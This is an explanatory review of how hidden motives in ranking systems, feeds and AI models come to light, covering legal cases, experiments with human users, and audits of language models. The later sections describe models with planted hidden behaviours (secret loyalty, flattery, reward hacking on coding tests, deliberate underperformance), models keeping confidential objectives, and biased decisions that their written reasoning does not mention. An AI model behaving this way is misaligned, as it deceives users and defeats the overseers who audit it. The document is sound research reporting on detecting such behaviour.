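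The alerts followed criteria set by people, not learned from data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies helped decide when doctors would see an alert, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. A doctor who knew the standards well might have noticed a strange recommendation, but the screen would not have shown who had paid for it.

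A federal investigation made the scheme public. In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million, including $26 million to settle the criminal charges, according to FDAnews' *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Settle Opioid Kickback Allegations* (2020). The company entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges as long as it meets their conditions. The National Law Review noted that this was the first criminal action against a health-records company, and that the agreement was meant to make Practice Fusion's conduct more transparent. The $145 million also covered other allegations, including failures to meet federal requirements for records software, so it does not measure the harm from the opioid alerts.

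Ring (2020) reported in *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case* that the court documents called the opioid company only "Pharma Co. X". Later that year Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included paying kickbacks to Practice Fusion.

The payments and their purpose are well established, but their effect on patients is not. The Department of Justice said that between 2014 and 2019 doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. Some of those doctors would have prescribed the same drug anyway. Estimating how many would have required comparing them with similar doctors who never saw the alerts.

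### Google Shopping

Google presents its search page as a list of the most relevant results. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had also used the page to promote its own price-comparison service in 13 European countries.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) describes how Google placed its own shopping results at the top of the page, in boxes with pictures and text. Competing comparison services appeared only as ordinary blue links, which Google's adjustment algorithms could push further down, while Google's own service was not subject to these demotions. The Commission said in 2017 that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

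Users could see the boxes, but they could not see that a rule lowering competitors' results did not apply to Google's own. Google's search combines many ranking methods, some learned from data. But people decided where the boxes went and which results the demotions could affect, so the favouritism did not depend on what any model had learned.

Rival services complained to the Commission, which then collected data on around 1.7 billion searches. In 2010, in tests separate from the Commission's shopping case, the economist Benjamin Edelman found what appeared to be fixed rules that put Google's own services first for some searches, according to Sandvig and colleagues. Google Health, for example, always came first in his searches for health terms. Google had publicly said that it would never use such rules. After some publicity, it stopped putting its own services first. Edelman's tests show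 that this sort of ranking can be detected without access to the code.

The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled one part of the decision, because the Commission had not proved even potential harm to competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. According to ADVANT Beiten's *The implications of the Google Shopping judgement* (2024), the case had lasted fourteen years.

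The Court of Justice said that Google's conduct was discriminatory in this market and these circumstances, but that a dominant company does not generally break the law by favoring its own products over competitors'. The case did not depend on whether Google had deceived its users. The claim that Google misled consumers appears in a press release by the competing service idealo, which EuropaWire (2024) published. Idealo was suing Google for damages at the time, so it had a financial interest in describing the ruling broadly.

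### X's feed

X's "For you" feed selects posts it predicts a user will find relevant. Critics suspect it also promotes the company's owner, Elon Musk, and his political views. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer, citing sources inside the company, reported that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden. No authority has confirmed this.

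The company, then called Twitter, published much of the feed's code on 31 March 2023. The system was partly learned and partly written by hand. A trained model predicted how likely a user was to like, share or reply to each post, and the feed ranked posts by a weighted sum of these predictions, using weights that people had set. A predicted reply, for example, counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

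Readers also found code that recorded whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used these labels only to measure the effects of changes to the feed, and it soon deleted them. Engineers could have used the labels to check that changes did not disadvantage either party or to make sure that Musk remained prominent, and readers could not tell from the code which they had done.

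The release left out the trained model, its training data and the code for choosing advertisements. Outsiders therefore could not run the feed to see what it would show a particular person. They also could not confirm that the company was using the code it had published, a problem Kroll and colleagues had raised about published rules in general. In January 2026 X released the code for a newer feed that relied more heavily on a learned model, but left out the weights, so readers could no longer see how much a reply counted compared with a like.

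*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, chose in early 2023 with the newest posts from accounts that users followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts the feed selected. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching away from it had no comparable effect.

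A feed that rewards replies will tend to promote posts that start arguments, whatever its owner believes, so neither result proves that anyone at X wanted this. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) comes closer to the question of motive. It reports that engagement with Musk's posts jumped in mid-July 2024 compared with other prominent accounts. But Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, just after an attempt on Trump's life, so a surge of public interest could explain at least part of the jump.

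### Grok's instructions

xAI, the sister company of the social network X, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on X. Grok is a language model trained on text, but xAI also steers it with written instructions that users normally don't see. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

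In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began to publish them. Publication makes some changes easy to spot, provided that xAI publishes the instructions it actually uses. But instructions are only one influence on a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, although the published instructions did not include this step. The behaviour presumably came from the model's training, which xAI had not published.

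The two instruction changes are the closest this case comes to a documented hidden motive. xAI acknowledged both and said that individuals had acted on their own, but no outside body has tested that explanation.

### The European decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty for non-compliance under the EU's Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, which exposed them to scams such as impersonation. Its public record of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable. X also failed to give researchers proper access to public data. Researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

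The Commission gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems. It found that X had fallen short of its transparency duties, but did not find that its feed was politically biased. X had published code, but few people could use it to predict what the feed would show, and X had obstructed access to the posts and advertisements that could reveal what users were actually shown.

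### How hidden motives come to light

| System | How suspicion arose | Strongest evidence about motive | Learned or written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Complaints from travel agents and rival airlines | Testimony by American's president | Hand-written ranking rules |
| Practice Fusion | Federal investigation | The company's admission | Hand-written alert criteria |
| Google Shopping | Complaints from rival services | Data on how Google placed its own and rivals' results | Favourable placement chosen by people |
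| X's feed | Insiders' accounts and outside tests | None that settles the matter | Learned predictions, hand-set weights |
| Grok | Users noticed odd answers | xAI's statements about changed instructions | Learned model, hand-written instructions |

Competitors are good at spotting a biased ranking because they lose money from it and can see their sales fall. They also have a reason to exaggerate, as the consultants' double counting in the SABRE dispute showed. A patient who received an unnecessary opioid prescription had no comparable way to notice the scheme, because she saw only her own doctor's advice and could not know what it would have been without the alert.

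Outside measurement is often faster than a legal case. Edelman published his tests in 2010, fourteen years before the Google Shopping case ended. But his tests, like other outside tests, could not establish a motive. The power to demand documents and testimony helps to do that.

Publishing code did not expose the hidden motive in any of the three cases that authorities resolved, though it might have helped in two. A 30-minute penalty on competitors' flights would have been obvious to anyone who read SABRE's rules, and a specialist might have noticed that Practice Fusion's criteria departed from medical standards. But neither company had a reason to publish the incriminating part voluntarily. The disclosure duty for reservation systems came only after complaints and an investigation had exposed the bias, and it mainly made the old practices harder to resume.

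These cases cannot show how common hidden motives are, because only exposed systems can be counted. Suppose 100 companies secretly rig a system against competitors and another 100 do so against customers. If half of the first group get caught but only one in twenty of the second, the public record will contain 50 cases of the first practice and 5 of the second. The first will look ten times as common, even though both are equally frequent. Some systems may also behave differently during inspections, which would keep them out of the record.

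The same problem affects the comparison between learned and hand-written systems. In all three resolved cases, people had directly chosen the biased rules or page designs. That may be because companies usually rig systems this way, or because such rigging is easier to prove than a self-serving choice of target label.

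## Experiments with people who are shown how a model works

Investigators who expose a faulty model often have months to work on it, but a loan officer or recruiter who uses one may have a few minutes for each case. Designers often propose showing these users how the model works, so that they can follow its good advice and overrule its mistakes. Researchers have tested this idea by giving several groups the same model, showing only some of them how it works, and comparing their decisions.

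### Catching a bad price estimate

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, some participants used a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom. The other half saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments on which the two models agreed, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

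People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. On average, participants would have made smaller errors if they had accepted every prediction unchanged.

The final apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and produced a price that was far too high. Everyone could see how many bedrooms and bathrooms there were, yet the people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't. The later experiments varied the conditions:

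| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

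Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. But a formula with two features isn't much to take in, and people may instead have accepted the price because they could see how it added up. The warning would help in either case, because it makes people think about the apartment itself, so the cause is uncertain. The effect did appear in three of the four experiments, and the researchers had predicted it before running the second.

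The formula was useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom. They were looking for a fault and could invent a case to reveal it, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another. Openness may therefore help an auditor find a model's weak points even if it doesn't help the people who use the model every day.

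### A loan model biased against women

Discrimination is hard to see in a single case. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 Americans to judge whether applicants on the lending website Prosper would repay small loans on time. The researchers added an invented sex or university to each application and deliberately trained the models to favour men. One version of the model used the applicant's sex as a feature, while the other used the university, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for being a woman.

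Each participant first judged ten applicants, five women and five men, with the model's prediction for each. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured equality by *parity*, the women's approval rate divided by the men's, as in the four-fifths rule.

The model's parity was 40% / 60% = 0.67, which fails the rule. A participant who approved one more woman but otherwise agreed with the model would have a parity of 60% / 60% = 1, and one who approved one fewer would have 20% / 60% = 0.33. Because a single decision could change a person's score this much, only averages over many people mean much.

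Some participants also saw a bar chart explaining each prediction, which showed how far each feature had pushed it towards "repaid" or "late". The model was a logistic regression, so the bars showed the terms it adds up to get a score.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men. In the college version, some people also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the estimated changes in parity, with "unclear" marking those that could easily be due to chance.

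| Comparison | Bias through sex | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +0.09 (unclear) | +0.04 (unclear) |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, without explanations | Not applicable | +0.06 (unclear) |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 (unclear) | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with explanations | Not applicable | +0.16 |
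| Everything, compared with no explanations or disclosure | +0.01 (unclear) | +0.03 (unclear) |

Explanations helped people notice the direct bias. People's rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.89 on a five-point scale when the chart showed that being a woman counted against an applicant, but did not clearly change when the chart showed a women's college instead.

In both versions, though, explanations made the decisions less equal. In the sex version, participants who saw explanations approved 13 percentage points fewer of the women, or about two fewer women for every three participants. They followed the model more closely even though they could see that it was unfair.

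Disclosing the bias and the college link led people to rate the college model as less fair, but without explanations it did not clearly change their decisions. A participant who knows that the model penalises women's colleges still has to work out which refusals the penalty caused, and the bar chart shows which ones. With explanations, the same disclosure raised parity by 0.16, but this mostly offset the drop in parity that the explanations had caused. People given both were not clearly fairer than people given neither. The results support disclosing a known bias wherever users see explanations, but they don't show that users need explanations.

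### Why people went along with the bias

The participants' comments suggest that some treated the explanation as a reason to agree with the model. Before the disclosure, people who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Those without the chart relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and some looked down on mixed colleges that the model favoured. After the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

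Some details of the design may have affected the results. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" as agreement with the model. Some people chose "neutral" because they had noticed the bias, so the figures may overstate how far people accepted it. The disclosure also included an instruction as well as information, since it said that decision-makers should follow the 80 percent rule. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, practice could explain some of the improvement, although people without explanations had the same practice and did not clearly improve.

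Explanations also appeared to make people more accurate, by about 4 percentage points in the sex version and 2 in the college version. But the researchers had assigned the invented traits so that men repaid more often, and measured accuracy against those outcomes. People were therefore marked correct for agreeing with the biased model, much as they would be if a hiring model were tested against prejudiced managers' ratings.

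Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found a similar effect with a cruder model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the American test for new lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

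The researchers showed 83 people this model's predictions for eight candidates, with varying amounts of extra detail. The fullest version included accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and the results of similar candidates. All of it was true, but it left out that the model used only race and sex. People who saw this version agreed with 82.6 percent of the predictions, compared with 69.5 percent for everyone else, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

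Correll and colleagues chose the details to mislead, so their experiment shows how a company could gain trust by publishing a lot of accurate information about a discriminatory model. It does not show what an honest explanation would do. Goyal and colleagues used bar charts that honestly showed which features mattered, and the charts still increased agreement with the bias.

### Telling people that a model is biased

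Another kind of explanation describes the model's record with each group instead of the reasons for one prediction. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested such explanations in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The profiles came from the COMPAS data, which the researchers altered so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for Black and white people and for men and women.

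Every participant made decisions alone, with a recommendation from an AI, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed. Daish and colleagues report that people's decisions were significantly less biased by race and by sex with the chart than when they decided alone. The improvement over recommendations without the chart was small. Overall accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions.

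Differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent conflict with Goyal and colleagues' results. Goyal and colleagues' model gave biased advice, so people who followed it more closely became less fair. Daish and colleagues used no real model. They generated the charts with random numbers and balanced the recommendations so that each group received the same mixture of right and wrong advice. A participant who followed every recommendation would have treated the groups equally, whatever the chart showed. Goyal and colleagues also never tested people without a model, so the two studies make different comparisons. Daish and colleagues' chart is closer to Goyal and colleagues' disclosure than to their explanations, since it shows a bias directly.

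There is a more serious problem with how Daish and colleagues measured bias. For each person, they took the difference between the share of Black and white prisoners denied parole, ignored its direction, and averaged the result over all participants. Chance alone produces such gaps. Someone who tossed a coin for four Black and four white prisoners might deny parole to three of one group and one of the other, a gap of 50 points with no prejudice at all. With n prisoners in each group, the average gap from coin tosses is

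C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The gap shrinks as n grows, and participants made more decisions in each successive condition:

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported gap by race, in points | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Reported gap by sex, in points | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
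| Gap expected from coin tosses, in points | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The reported gaps by race are almost exactly what would be expected if participants had decided each case by tossing a coin. The expected gaps would be smaller if participants denied parole much more or less than half the time, but they would still shrink by about the same proportion from one condition to the next. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions, but the close match makes that hard to accept. They could check by comparing eight decisions per person from each condition. Until someone does, the experiment is very weak evidence that the chart reduced bias.

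Better evidence that plain warnings help comes from a study of errors unrelated to discrimination. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A pretend AI gave correct advice except on one type of picture, which it always got wrong. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those pictures while using it. Students told that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 percent, and those told the equivalent, that 80 percent were correct, misclassified 20 percent. The difference between these last two groups could be due to chance.

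The warning did not remove the AI's influence. In a later experiment, people who had received a general warning still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without it. The task was also easy, so a student who doubted the advice could look at the picture again, while a loan officer cannot check so easily whether an applicant will repay.

Someone also has to know about a bias before anyone can warn users of it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method to identify which features acted as unjustified proxies in a particular decision. So far it is a proof of concept, with examples from German credit data. If it worked on real systems, an explanation could reveal the link between a women's college and sex before an auditor discovered it.

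### Finding bias on a dashboard

Another approach is to give users the figures for each group and let them look for bias themselves. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with human resources specialists to build a dashboard for this. For a model that suggests vacancies to job seekers, it shows four measures of fairness for each group, including the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The 10,000 candidates were invented, and the researchers had planted disadvantages for women, older people and people who did not speak the local language, so they knew which biases the data contained.

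In one experiment, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard that showed how fairly a model treated different groups. Each participant chose a trait, such as age or sex, and named the group that the model treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, usually by naming the trait instead of the group. The result is modest because the dashboard displayed a fairness score for each group and the participants had just completed a tutorial.

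Most people who found the bias barely understood the figures. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6 percent before the tasks and 43.2 percent afterwards. A higher score did not predict success in finding the worst-treated group. People's confidence in their understanding depended more on how familiar they already felt with fairness measures than on how much they understood. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. When the researchers asked what else might have contributed to a bias, only ten people used the page designed to answer this.

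The only significant predictor of success was the time people spent on the tasks. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that finding bias takes time, which is plausible, but they did not assign people to work for longer or shorter periods, so more careful people may have both spent longer and done better. The study also had no comparison group without the dashboard, and nobody made a hiring decision, so it cannot show whether the dashboard would make hiring fairer. Most people did find the worst-treated group after a single short session, which is a useful first step.

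### Professionals, practice and stakes

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. The largest relevant study gives little reason to expect professionals to do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, the study was about advice rather than explanations, so it does not show whether experts would make better use of a bar chart than Goyal and colleagues' participants did.

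Explanations sometimes make doctors' diagnoses slightly more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent when it came with an explanation, though only 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which an AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, but that further gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

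A dermatologist can compare an explanation with what she knows about skin cancer, but Goyal and colleagues' participants didn't know how attending a particular college affects loan repayment, which may be why they deferred to the chart. Across many kinds of task, though, the average benefit seems small. Vicente and Matute cite a recent meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, notes that explanations can make people more confident and make an AI seem more useful without improving people's decisions.

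The tasks were also short. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged 20 loan applications, and Correll and colleagues' only eight exam candidates, while a loan officer might see thousands of cases and gradually learn where a model goes wrong. But learning requires feedback, which a lender gets only on the applicants it approves. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment, still far shorter than a year in a job, in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

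Low stakes could have affected the results in either direction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so participants earned nothing extra for catching a three-bathroom mistake. A bank employee who could face a complaint might look harder for mistakes. She might also find it safer to agree with the model, because her employer is more likely to ask why she overruled it than why she followed it.

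## Experiments that search language models for hidden behaviour

An investigator looking for a hidden tendency in a language model has no short formula to read, and the tendency could be almost anything. To test whether such searches work, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, training four copies for each behaviour, 56 in all. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in ordinary answers. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, depended on the context. Asking the models about the behaviour seldom produced an admission.

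The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

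| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Many answers that the tool began and the model finished | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many fragments of plain text that the model continued | 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

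The three best tools used another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator used the same three techniques but had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The 58.0 percent averages two very different results. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and the best tool found the behaviour in about 85 percent of investigations of these models. The other half had learned from example conversations, and for these the published figures imply a success rate of about 31 percent. In the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. Nobody knows which group of models a company's real product would resemble.

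Success also depended on the behaviour. Ordinary chat revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. Sheshadri and colleagues report that chat often failed to bring out subtler behaviours, including the secret loyalty to Russia, and a company with a hidden motive would presumably prefer a subtle version too.

### Looking inside the model

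Five of the tools used *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. One tool, for example, listed the concepts that seemed to be active, and another described the activations in ordinary words. On the document-trained models that were easier to investigate, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on the easier conversation-trained models, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on the harder models of both kinds.

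One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator uncovered it in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. The investigator succeeded 8 times with the list of active concepts, which included AI governance and criticism of government, and 14 times with the descriptions in ordinary words. But two of the tools that generate many prompts led to success 15 times without any access to the model's internals.

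Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped the investigator find this. When the investigator could make the model write messages as a user, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies.

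Access to a model's internals may matter more for finding other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which investigators without such access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model that already knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Tools that scored well alone often failed to improve the investigations, and the researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*.

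Part of the explanation is that investigators often did not use their tools. They never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. Similarly, most people who tried the fairness dashboard ignored the page on possible causes of bias. Tools could also mislead investigators. Those that read the records of earlier tests questioned the model roughly one-third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, which was not among the 14 planted behaviours.

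Clues are also easier to recognise when one knows the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the results needed to pass the tests. The list of active concepts included the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue for someone who knows about the cheating. The investigator didn't know about it and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

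A more capable investigator might close some of this gap. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a single planted objective.

### Planted behaviours and real motives

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a real company's hidden motive. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that developed throughout training could be more spread out. For example, training an assistant to maximise subscription renewals might slightly slant thousands of its answers without producing a distinct behaviour that an investigator could name.

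In other ways the experiment was harder than a real inspection. The models' outputs named an invented company as their maker, and some of the behaviours were arbitrary, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. A real inspector knows who made a system and how the maker earns money, so she can start with likely motives, for example by checking whether a shop's AI assistant favours the shop's own brands. She may also be able to demand internal documents.

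The experiment cannot show how often an investigator would accuse an honest company, because every model had a planted behaviour. The investigator also counted as successful if any one of its ten guesses was right, but a regulator would have to follow up all ten. Finding a tendency also does not establish a motive, since a model could learn to promote itself from its training text without anyone at the company wanting that.

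### Training models to report their objectives

An inspector could ask a model about its objectives if its answers were reliable. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make such answers reliable. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of the exchanges involved a secret objective.

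They then gave the model longer tasks, with a second objective in its instructions that it had to keep confidential. In one task it arranged travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. In another it worked as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address. Afterwards the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective, and scored the answers with

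F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of true admissions, FP the number of false ones, and FN the number of false denials. A perfect score is 1. If a model had a hidden objective in 100 cases and none in another 100, then 97 true admissions and one false one would give 194/198, or 0.98. That was the trained model's average score. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0.

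Further questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When Li and colleagues also gave the trained model an innocent cover story, the questions recovered just as much in three of the four tasks. Asking whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well, partly because booking expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful. An inspector looking for a commercial motive would do better to ask about objectives than about harm.

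The main limitation is that the model's objectives were in its written instructions, as Grok's were, and not in its training. Anyone who can read the instructions doesn't need to question the model. Li and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe an objective it has absorbed through training. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When the operator's instructions conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the operator 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent before. Some admissions may therefore reflect disobedience more than honesty, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

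The method could be most useful if AI developers applied it before selling a model to other companies. A customer could then ask a shop's AI assistant whether it had undisclosed instructions. A shop that wanted to keep such instructions secret would have a reason to buy a different model.

### Written reasoning as evidence of bias

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model rejected an applicant because of her race, an inspector might hope to find that reason there.

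Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to make hiring decisions about CVs that differed only in signals of race or sex, and warned them not to discriminate. In simple tests the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as did most of the clear gaps that outside testers found in recent models. Those tests mostly used short, standard instructions, so they may have understated the bias in real products.

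Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had another model review it. They found no mention of race or sex as a justification in the conditions where the decisions were biased. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed. Its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal in any of them.

Access to the models' internals was more informative. In models whose activations they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found the direction in which the average activations for two groups differed, and removed the difference with

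v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the activation, u is a direction of length 1, v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, b would be 2, and the edit would set every candidate's value to 2. The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Most of the models lost little general ability, although one scored 3.7 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

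The edit also reduced bias when a CV signalled race only through a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks had derived the edit from other data, in which names and explicit statements signalled race, so this is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. Neither the models' decisions nor their written reasoning could have shown that. But the researchers knew they were looking for race and sex, whereas AuditBench's investigator did not know what to look for.

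Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that nobody has listed in advance. A language model reads some applications, proposes attributes that might matter, and writes versions of each application with and without each attribute. The method reports a hidden bias if the attribute significantly changes the tested model's decisions and that model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

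Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found biases in favour of women and minorities, and some models also preferred loan applications in formal language or from people with better English. In one case, a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The applicant's debts and income were identical, but the model's reasoning treated the debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

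To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 ways, and the method detected 34 of them. The method can miss any attribute that the first language model does not propose. The individual findings are less certain than the overall pattern, because about a third of the reported biases had a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero.

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds far more openly than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok noted such details but called them irrelevant, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether they affected the decision.

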